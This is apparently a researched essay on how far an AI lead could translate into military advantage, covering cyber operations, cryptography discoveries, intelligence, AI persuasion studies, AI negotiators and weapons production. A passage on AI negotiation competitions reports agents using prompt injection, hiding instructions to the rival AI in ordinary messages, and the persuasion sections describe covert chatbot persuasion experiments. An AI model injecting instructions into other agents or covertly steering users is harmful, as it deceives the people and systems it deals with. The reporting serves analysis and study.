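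Scale also makes such a plan fragile, because an attacker usually loses access to a system once the defender discovers the intrusion. Suppose an attacker has broken into 200 systems and has to wait three months for the right moment. If each intrusion has a 1 percent chance of discovery per month, independently of the others, the chance that the defender finds none of them is 0.99^600, or about 1 in 400. These numbers are invented, and real intrusions are not independent. An AI that used the same methods everywhere would have a better chance of escaping notice, but a single discovery could expose most of the campaign. An attacker that strikes as soon as it gets in avoids this problem, but the timing of the war then depends on how quickly its hackers succeed.

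The most important military systems are often isolated from other networks, a precaution known as an air gap. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even AGI would have no reliable way to cross one. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, did cross one, probably on a portable drive that somebody plugged in. But such an operation depends on having people in the right place, and a state cannot copy people as it can copy an AI. Nuclear command systems are among the hardest to reach for the same reason, so a state with a lead in AI might still be unable to disarm a nuclear rival through cyberattacks.

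The effects of even a successful cyberattack tend to be temporary. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the utilities restored it within hours. A temporary blackout is most useful to an attacker whose missiles or troops are ready to exploit it, so a disarming strike may still have to wait for conventional forces that take years to build.

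Russia had such forces in place when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. About an hour before the invasion, it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine kept fighting, and the first Starlink terminals arrived within days. Weisiger points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal but never came close to disabling Ukrainian society.

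Ukraine's experience is good evidence of how well a determined country can recover, but weaker evidence about AI, since Russia relied on human hackers and Sulmeyer expects AI to relieve their scarcity. Ukraine also had eight years of practice against Russian attacks and extensive foreign help. A country without either might do worse, particularly against a campaign many times larger. Still, more hackers would not by themselves overcome isolated systems and quick repairs. Cyber superiority looks more likely to give the leading country a large advantage in the first few days of a war than to leave a major power defenseless. Weisiger agrees that cyber is where AGI would most plausibly outperform humans, but he objects to the inference that fighting better means winning outright.

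### Whether AI favors attack or defense

Attackers depend on flaws in software. An AI that can find these flaws can also help developers fix them, ideally before release. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND argue that AI will favor the defender in the long run because there will be fewer flaws to exploit. They also expect a transition period in which the attacker may gain.

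Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The leader's AI can find 80 of them, and the rival's weaker AI can find 50 of those 80. If the rival fixes everything it finds, the leader still has 30 flaws to use. Once the rival has an equally good AI, it can find and fix those 30 as well. The leader can therefore use them for the length of its lead plus the time the rival needs for repairs. With a lead of four to seven months, slow repairs could easily account for most of the total.

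AI can easily speed up finding a flaw, writing an exploit and tricking an employee, according to a 2026 study by the US National Academies. Repairs are often slow and harder to speed up, because defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and change systems that other systems depend on. The National Academies therefore expects attackers to gain in the near term. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. Many hospitals and water utilities will not manage that, partly because some run equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

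Meanwhile, the number of possible attackers is growing. RAND tested people on hacking challenges that novices had found very difficult in 2025, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work. Users with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour with an AI agent, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

Not everyone expects defenders to have the advantage. A defender has to find every important flaw, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Programmers and AI also keep writing code with new flaws, and software updates can't stop employees from giving away passwords. CNAS (2025) worried that the most powerful AI would be expensive to run, which could favor attackers further. The prices in AISI's tests make this less of a concern for now. A company that can attack a copy of its own network for $168 can afford to do so every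 week, although it also has to pay someone to fix the flaws the AI finds.

I find RAND's long-run argument more convincing for well-run militaries and large technology companies than for everyone else.

Armed forces can replace old systems and install fixes quickly, and they are the targets an attacker would most need to disable to disarm a country. During the transition, a leader's cyber advantage will probably be greatest against civilian systems, where it can do a lot of harm without weakening the rival's armed forces much.

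The leader also has to choose between fixing software flaws and exploiting them, because rival countries run much of the same software. If the United States reports a flaw to the developer, the fix protects American banks and hospitals, but China can install it too. If the United States keeps the flaw secret to use as a weapon, its own systems stay open to anyone whose AI finds the same flaw. A model that anyone can download might be able to find it four to seven months later, based on AISI's figures.

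## Intelligence about rivals

States break into each other's networks far more often to gather information than to cause damage. A government that knows what a rival has and what it plans to do can aim its weapons better, negotiate better terms and stop preparing for threats that do not exist. AI could quickly add to what a government knows, because intelligence agencies already hold huge archives of intercepted messages and satellite images that nobody has had time to examine. An agency with a better model could run it over the whole archive in weeks.

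### Collection and analysis

On September 10, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted two messages in Arabic hinting that something would happen the next day, but did not translate them until September 12. Faster translation might not have helped, because the messages named no place or target, but AI can remove most of this kind of delay. An agency that recorded a million phone calls a day would need 20,000 linguists to keep up if each translated fifty calls a day. A language model could translate every call and pass on the few hundred that look important.

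Translation gives the leader little advantage, since older and open-weight models already do it well. A lead probably matters more for combining sources. When a missile brigade leaves its base, a satellite may photograph an empty garage, a few soldiers' phones may go silent and a nearby depot may order extra fuel. Each sign means little alone, but an AI that checked every garage, phone and fuel order every day could notice the pattern. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the same method might in principle help find submarines, though he doubts it would work well enough to threaten a nuclear deterrent.

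AI cannot analyze information that nobody has collected, so an AI lead is most useful to a state that already has many satellites, cable taps and agents. A state without them would need years to build them up.

Codebreaking can also let a state read its rival's private messages. In late 1921, American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates at a naval conference in Washington. Japan was demanding seven tons of battleships for every ten American tons, but the telegrams showed that it would settle for six. The Americans held out and got six, although they had to promise not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

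### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

AI produced two sets of codebreaking results in late 2026, and people often confused them. Anthropic published one on November 30. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The American post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, designed to withstand quantum computers, use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient.

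The attack needs a large quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a lattice built from a fixed number of blocks of size n, its running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. Doubling n squares the running time of a typical exponential attack. If this attack took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps only from 2^64 to 2^81.

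The attack is far from practical. Anthropic had shared its results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Both standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, so the improvement for large n does not apply directly. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography because quantum computers could break the older systems much more easily. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which issued the standards, remains confident in them and wants organizations to switch faster.

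An intelligence service that had kept the lattice attack secret could not have used it to read any messages. At most, the service would have had a head start on improving the attack and a reason to avoid structured lattices itself.

The other discoveries concern cryptography in use today. On December 2, NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and urged operators of classified and military networks to switch immediately. In a joint statement, NSA and two other US agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work. Britain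 had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. They have not disclosed their methods or named the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspects an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that takes less computation than it should, even if it still takes too much for anyone to carry out.

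None of this is confirmed. If Valsorda is right, the weakness might affect Chinese systems too, because China's national standard, SM2, also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve.

### What a secret break is worth

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which two computers use to agree on a secret key. Anyone who can break this step can recover the key and read the rest of the conversation, even if it was recorded years ago. Public-key cryptography also provides digital signatures, which prove that a software update comes from its maker. An agency that could forge these signatures could install its own software on a target's machines and use it for the network intrusions that cyber operations depend on.

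Such a break would still miss much of what a rival most wants to hide. Governments can protect their most sensitive messages with secret keys that couriers deliver by hand, which leaves no public-key step to attack. Breaking each key may also take a great deal of computing, in which case even a rich agency would have to choose its targets carefully. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to exploit the 2026 discovery, which he thinks will remain "the domain of national security".

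How long the advantage lasts depends on what the agency does with it.

| Use of the break | What ends it | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new messages of a careful target | The target switches algorithms | Months to a year or two |
| Reading new messages of a slow target | The target switches algorithms | Possibly into the 2030s |
| Reading messages already recorded | The secrets stop mattering | Decades in some cases |
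| Forging signatures on hard-to-update devices | The owner replaces the hardware | The life of the device |

The estimates in the table are rough, but organizations' plans for switching give some idea of the range. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish switching in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for everything else.

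A target may also change its codes without learning that anyone has broken them. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, although it still believed the system was secure. Britain, which had been reading the submarines' messages, could not read them again for ten months.

Washington urged everybody to switch algorithms to protect American systems, and in doing so gave up part of any intelligence advantage. China now has a reason to change its own algorithms even if it hasn't found the weakness. But Chinese intelligence cannot read the American messages it has recorded until it finds the method, so keeping the method secret is still useful.

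It may not stay secret for long, because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, which suggests that other laboratories with similar models could too. Reuters cites anonymous sources who say the NSA is considering security clearances for such research and a right to see important findings first (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They also say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their work at the agency's request. The NSA has disputed such reports and says it is not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

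One of Reuters' sources put Anthropic's delay at nearly two months, and noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. A pause that long would use up most of a 90-day lead. Soghoian, a security researcher, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right over a few years, but an agency that already has a large archive could learn a great deal in a few months.

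AI can also destroy an intelligence advantage. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. If the NSA did know, the companies' discoveries exposed a secret it held and pushed its targets to switch.

### The missile gap

The missile gap is a good test of what a country can gain from better intelligence, because the United States learned a great deal about Soviet forces in a short time. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States was. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

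The first successful American spy satellite returned its film that August. In June 1961 American intelligence still thought the Soviet Union probably had 50 to 100 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. By September, with more photographs of the likely bases, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was even lower, probably four to six. The United States had dozens of comparable missiles, more on submarines, and well over a thousand bombers.

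Washington used this knowledge in its dispute with Moscow over Berlin. On October 21, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. Khrushchev learned from the announcement that the Americans also knew how few missiles he had, and that his bluff no longer worked.

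The speech had less effect on Soviet policy. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier. The Berlin Wall stayed up, and on October 30 the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb in history. During the crisis, White House staff had studied a surprise attack on the small Soviet force, but Kennedy did not order one. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed and partly to protect Fidel Castro's government.

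The United States kept building after it knew that it was ahead, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The photographs did relieve American leaders of a false fear during a dangerous year, which may have been their most important effect.

### From forces to intentions

AI makes it easier to count a rival's missile launchers, but working out the rival's intentions is a harder problem. On September 19, 1962, American analysts concluded that Khrushchev was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because he had never taken such a risk abroad. The missiles were already arriving by then, and a spy plane photographed them on October 14. Analysts still could not tell from the photographs why Khrushchev had sent the missiles or what he would accept in exchange for removing them.

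Sometimes a government's intentions are in writing, as Japan's were in 1921, and learning them depends mostly on getting access to the text and processing it. But a government that fears AI surveillance can keep sensitive decisions off phones and computer networks. Osama bin Laden's last hideout had no telephone or internet service, and the CIA took almost ten years to find him, eventually by following a courier. A government that worked this way would act more slowly and coordinate less well, which would itself help its rival.

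A rival's intentions may also be impossible to discover because its leaders have not yet decided what to do. In December 2021, American officials described Russia's plan to invade Ukraine in some detail but said they did not know whether Vladimir Putin had decided to carry it out. Even an AI with access to every document in the Kremlin might only have been able to estimate the probability of an invasion.

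Such predictions are difficult partly because wars are rare. Suppose a rival intends to attack in one crisis out of a hundred, and an AI recognizes 95 percent of these cases but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of other crises. Out of 10,000 crises, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Better models could reduce the false alarms, but there are few past cases to train or test them on.

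Rivals will also try to deceive the AI. An army can build inflatable launchers and use AI to fill its networks with fake orders and conversations. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that adversaries could corrupt the data that military AI relies on, while commanders see only the options the AI has selected. Combining many sources makes deception harder, because a fake launcher then also needs fake fuel orders and fake signals from soldiers' phones. Combining sources doesn't help much if the rival controls several of them.

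Even a correct answer is useful only if officials believe it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would accept without question an AI's claim to know "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A president would have good reason to hesitate, since the AI could not test its claim without starting a war. Officials can also believe a wrong answer. In the early 1980s, the Soviet KGB fed thousands of indicators into a computer model meant to warn of an American attack. KGB officers abroad sent in alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, even though many of the officers did not believe the reports.

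### Whether transparency makes war less likely

Knowing more about a rival makes a state less afraid of surprise. This works best when each side can observe the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance with arms control treaties. Each could then verify that the other was not secretly preparing a much larger force. Each also had weapons that could survive an attack even if the other knew how many there were.

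An AI lead would let the leader see its rival's forces much better than the rival could see the leader's. The leader might feel safer, but a rival that knew its forces were exposed would have more to fear from waiting. Suppose the rival would lose F if it struck first, S if the leader struck first, and nothing if neither attacked. If the rival thinks the leader will attack with probability p, it does better by striking first when p is greater than F/S. With F at 60 and S at 80, the rival would have to be more than 75 percent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. If exposure lets the leader destroy much more of the rival's force, so that S rises to 150, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

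These numbers are invented, and exposure would probably raise F as well, because the leader could aim its retaliation better. The rival also has safer options than attacking. It can move its forces more often, build more of them or buy decoys. Other responses are more dangerous, such as launching missiles on warning of an attack or letting local commanders fire without orders from the capital.

The danger depends on whether the rival knows how much the leader can see. A rival that doesn't know has no new reason to act early, but the leader can't openly use its knowledge to pressure that rival. Gilpatric gave up that secrecy in his speech to expose Khrushchev's bluff, and within a year Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba.

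## Persuasion and negotiation

A government that cannot tell what a rival intends could try to change the rival's mind. Persuasion needs no factories, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a developer could deploy a persuasive AI almost as soon as it finished training the model. C in the formula for the leader's window would then be close to zero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence.

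A state could try to persuade a rival's public, negotiators, officials or leaders. Most of the experiments below tested members of the public, who are the easiest to recruit but usually have the least say over whether their country arms, fights or gives in.

### AI against expert persuaders

In text conversations, AI is already more persuasive than people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for around 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

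The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
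| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won mostly by producing more arguments. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

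In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers who had worked for the charity's former fundraising firm.

A better model adds little persuasive power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on more than 42,000 people in Britain. Ten times as much training compute made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. Giving it information about the individual user added less than half a point.

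The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Using those predictions, a small open-weight model that could run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. If the United States put its whole nine-to-one compute advantage into a larger model, the 2025 results suggest a gain of about 1.5 points, which China could make up with better training. A lead in AI therefore looks less valuable for persuasion than for hacking. However, both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither can show what a superintelligence could do.

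### From a changed opinion to political power

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. Outside a laboratory, the persuader first has to get people to listen.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of that group had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

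The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, indistinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive three-question measure detected a small effect.

Covert persuasion failed partly because four in ten users in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Passing remarks were also much less persuasive than sustained argument. Velez and his co-authors estimate that users who did receive the covert arguments moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation.

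More forceful persuasion would have been risky, because users already rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But the chatbot's covert persuasion came only from changes to its instructions, so a company that trained a model specifically for this purpose might do better.

Political campaigns have the same trouble getting attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted in the 2026 midterms replied to its AI text messages. At that rate, a campaign that texted ten million people would get 170,000 replies. If the AI moved everyone who replied as far as the open conversation in the experiment did, the campaign would gain about 36,000 supporters, or 0.36 percent of the people it texted. That could decide a very close election, but the assumption is generous, because only 10 to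 20 percent of those who replied to the real campaign stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion has not worked in the real world. Republican groups paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) identifies James Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates, and he won his Senate race in Texas. These results make it unlikely that AI advertising had a large effect, but they are poor evidence about chatbots, because advertisements don't hold conversations with voters and because an effect of half a point could not be detected with a four-point polling error.

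Most changes of opinion also don't last. In the 2025 study, around 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, a follow-up after five to ten months found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. A state could still time a campaign for the last days before a vote, but it would have to keep campaigning to hold a foreign public's support for years.

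People also don't always act on a new opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most action, so a shift on a 100-point attitude scale is a poor guide to what people will do.

Votes for a national leader may be harder to influence than support for a policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a 2025 study in which a chatbot moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points after about six minutes. None of these experiments tested whether a change of opinion led to a change in a government's decision. If a candidate helped by a foreign state wins, that help may not be the reason, and the winner may not do what the state wanted.

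The United States would find it especially hard to use this route against China, which blocks most Western platforms and chatbots and holds no competitive national elections. American voters are much easier to reach. A hostile state may not need to win them over, because doubt might be enough to weaken their support for defending an ally. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but could not make them more confident.

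### AI negotiators

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students from an elite business school bargain with GPT-5 over the price of a property or the terms of a job. GPT-5 did at least as well as the students, who had just taken a negotiation course. Separately, the researchers gave models software to track the other side's preferences and plan each round. It helped weak models much more than strong ones, so a follower could use such software to make up some of the leader's advantage.

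Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) more directly measures what a better negotiator is worth. The company had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees, and in some runs it randomly assigned each person either its best model, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not notice the difference. They rated their deals as fair as people with Opus did, and 11 of the 28 who had tried both models preferred their results with Haiku.

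A government with a weaker AI might also fail to notice that it was getting worse terms, although it would use its best model and have officials to check every clause of a treaty. The gap between Opus, a flagship model, and Haiku, a cheap one, may be wider or narrower than the gap created by a lead of several months.

AI negotiators also have weaknesses that a diplomat could exploit. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people got their way by persisting or by writing manipulative prompts. Qian, Zhu and colleagues found in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) that GPT-4o earned about as much as humans in a trading game but made more generous offers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may bargain harder.

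*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. Some agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the other side's AI in an ordinary message. A foreign ministry would be reckless to let an AI sign anything if a rival could take over the AI this way, so the ministry is more likely to use AI as an adviser.

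Even a perfect negotiator is limited by the other side's alternatives, because a state should reject any deal that it values less than walking away. Suppose a rival values an island at 100 and expects to lose 30 to sanctions if it refuses to give the island up. Refusing leaves it with 70, so it will accept only a settlement worth more than 70. A clever negotiator might leave the rival with 71 where an ordinary one would have left it with 85. To get the island for nothing, the leader must ensure that the rival would lose more than 100 by refusing, or make it believe that it would. Similarly, the American codebreakers of 1921 could find out the lowest ratio of battleships that Tokyo would accept, but they could not lower it.

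### Persuading a rival's leaders

An AI that could change a leader's mind about the consequences of refusing a demand would be far more useful than one that only bargained well. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States uses AI-designed propaganda to convince China's elite that China would lose a war over Taiwan. Combined with a series of small demands, this might overcome China's nuclear deterrent without fighting. The essay predicts that superhuman persuasion would be very effective against a person who has no AI to help.

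Weisiger replies that no message, however well written, would convince policymakers or soldiers to act against their core interests. This is probably true of an open appeal to surrender, but leaders can be badly wrong about how to protect those interests. In 1941 Stalin wanted the Soviet Union to survive, yet he dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion, partly because he suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into the war. An AI would have a better chance of persuading leaders if it told them something they already wanted to believe and could not easily check.

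Stalin's mistake also shows that suspicion can lead a government to reject the truth. Weisiger expects people who suspect AI propaganda to resist a foreign power more strongly. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans that seems to be evidence against this. Labeling a message as AI-generated made it no less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. But the topics included whether colleges should pay student athletes, and the label did not name a hostile government as the sender. Weisiger's point seems sound for messages that openly come from an enemy, but suspicion offers less protection against an argument that reaches a minister through a trusted aide who got it from a chatbot.

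A leader's best defense against a rival's persuasion may be an AI adviser. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that such advisers would stop a rival from manipulating leaders at will, because leaders would trust their own AI more and because that AI would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

That second advantage is doubtful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them. However, a later correction reversed the damage, and an adviser's purpose would be to correct false claims.

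A leader's adviser might not need to be as capable as the attacker's AI. Today's models persuade mainly by producing claims faster than people can examine them, and a government can remove that advantage by slowing the discussion. An adviser could spend a day checking the claims and give the leader a short memo to discuss with colleagues. A superintelligence might find arguments that survive this scrutiny, but it would have to convince several people who can discuss them with each other.

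China has strong models of its own and could provide its leaders with such advisers. A government that rents its AI from the leading country would be in a worse position, because the adviser itself could be used to persuade its leaders. Velez and his co-authors note that outsiders can detect this by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. The dependent government could run such tests itself if it had people who could recognize a slanted answer.

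## From new weapon designs to fielded forces

Hacking, codebreaking and persuasion mostly run on computers that an AI leader already owns. To defeat an army, the leader also needs weapons in large numbers and soldiers who know how to use them. The United States takes about eleven years on average to go from starting a major new weapon program to having the first usable units. A short AI lead can matter on the battlefield only if AI removes most of those years, or if the leader chooses weapons that take far less time to field.

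### How long American programs take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programs. Of these, 43 took an average of 132 months to reach initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 have not reached it yet and expect to take 149 months on average. GAO thinks that second average will rise, because several programs have postponed tests and other milestones without postponing their delivery dates.

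These programs include nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, so the average is a poor guide to simple weapons. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The F-15EX, an updated 1970s fighter, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

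AI could help mature a technology and write much of the software whose development delays programs. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it. But GAO also blames delays on a process that locks in a weapon's requirements years in advance, before design begins. Even if an AI finished the design in a week, it would be working from old requirements unless officials changed the process.

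### Design and testing

The most quoted example of a faster process is a small cruise missile called RAACM. Divergent (2025), a California manufacturer that uses AI design software, 3D printing and robotic assembly, announced that it and the missile's designer, CoAspire, had gone from the start of design to a first flight in 16 weeks. Divergent delivered the first fuselages, wings and fins by week 10. Lockheed Martin's *The CMMT Fast Track to Flight* gives ten months from initial concept to first flight for another compact cruise missile. Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the missiles.

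In The Daily Signal's *AI Isn't the Future of Our National Security. It's the Present*, three former American officials cite the 16 weeks and claim that AI is getting weapons fielded "in weeks rather than years". But the missile has flown only once, which does not make it a fielded weapon.

The Air Force wanted RAACM for its Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM) program, which is meant to supply Ukraine. It asked companies for proposals in August 2024, according to Defence Industry Europe's *United States speeds delivery of new ERAM cruise missiles to Ukraine*. Production began in spring 2025, and Kyiv Post's *US Successfully Tests Ukraine-Bound ERAM Missile as Deliveries Near* gives October 2026 as the planned delivery date for the first 840 missiles. Before delivery, the Air Force had to check that the warhead worked. DefenseScoop's *Air Force conducts live test of low-cost cruise missile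 developed for Ukraine* (2026) describes a January 2026 warhead test that used a competing missile from Zone 5 Technologies. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force asks industry for new cruise missile for Ukraine*, reported that in November the Air Force was still looking for contractors to mass-produce ERAM.

The plan allowed 26 months from the request for proposals to the first large delivery, which is five times as fast as GAO's average. Even if AI had eliminated the 16 weeks, the program would have saved less than four months.

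AI can simulate thousands of test flights, pick the few real tests engineers would learn most from, and analyze the results in minutes. Cheap prototypes also let engineers run tests in parallel. Simulations are least reliable for things nobody has measured, such as how a new material ages in storage or how an enemy's latest jammer behaves. Engineers need real tests for these, and after a failure they have to make repairs and test again. Ukraine saves time by trying out cheap drones in combat and accepting that many will fail, but a government could hardly do the same with a nuclear submarine.

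### Factories and components

Expanding weapons production can take years even when nothing new has to be invented. The United States made about 14,000 155-millimeter artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Three years later, despite ample money and a century-old design, it made about 40,000 a month, well short of its goal of 100,000. It had to install new production lines and find more explosives and metal parts.

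The most detailed estimate of how fast industry could build robots comes from the research organization Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, so that money is no longer a constraint. They then estimate how fast the world could be making robots by the end of 2030.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable annual rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
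|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. More than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well. Epoch's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million, and 20 million is near the upper limit. A billion drones a year looks hard to reach, mainly because of the propellers.

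Epoch also looked at how much past emergencies sped up production. A multiplier of 2 in the next table means output doubled every year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
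| World first-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the emergency multiplied output's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock today would make output of quadruped robots double every 5 to 8 months, and output of mature products such as drones and robotic arms double every 10 to 16 months. The same method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Epoch's own range is lower because the need for new factories and scarce parts would slow growth in output for the first year or more.

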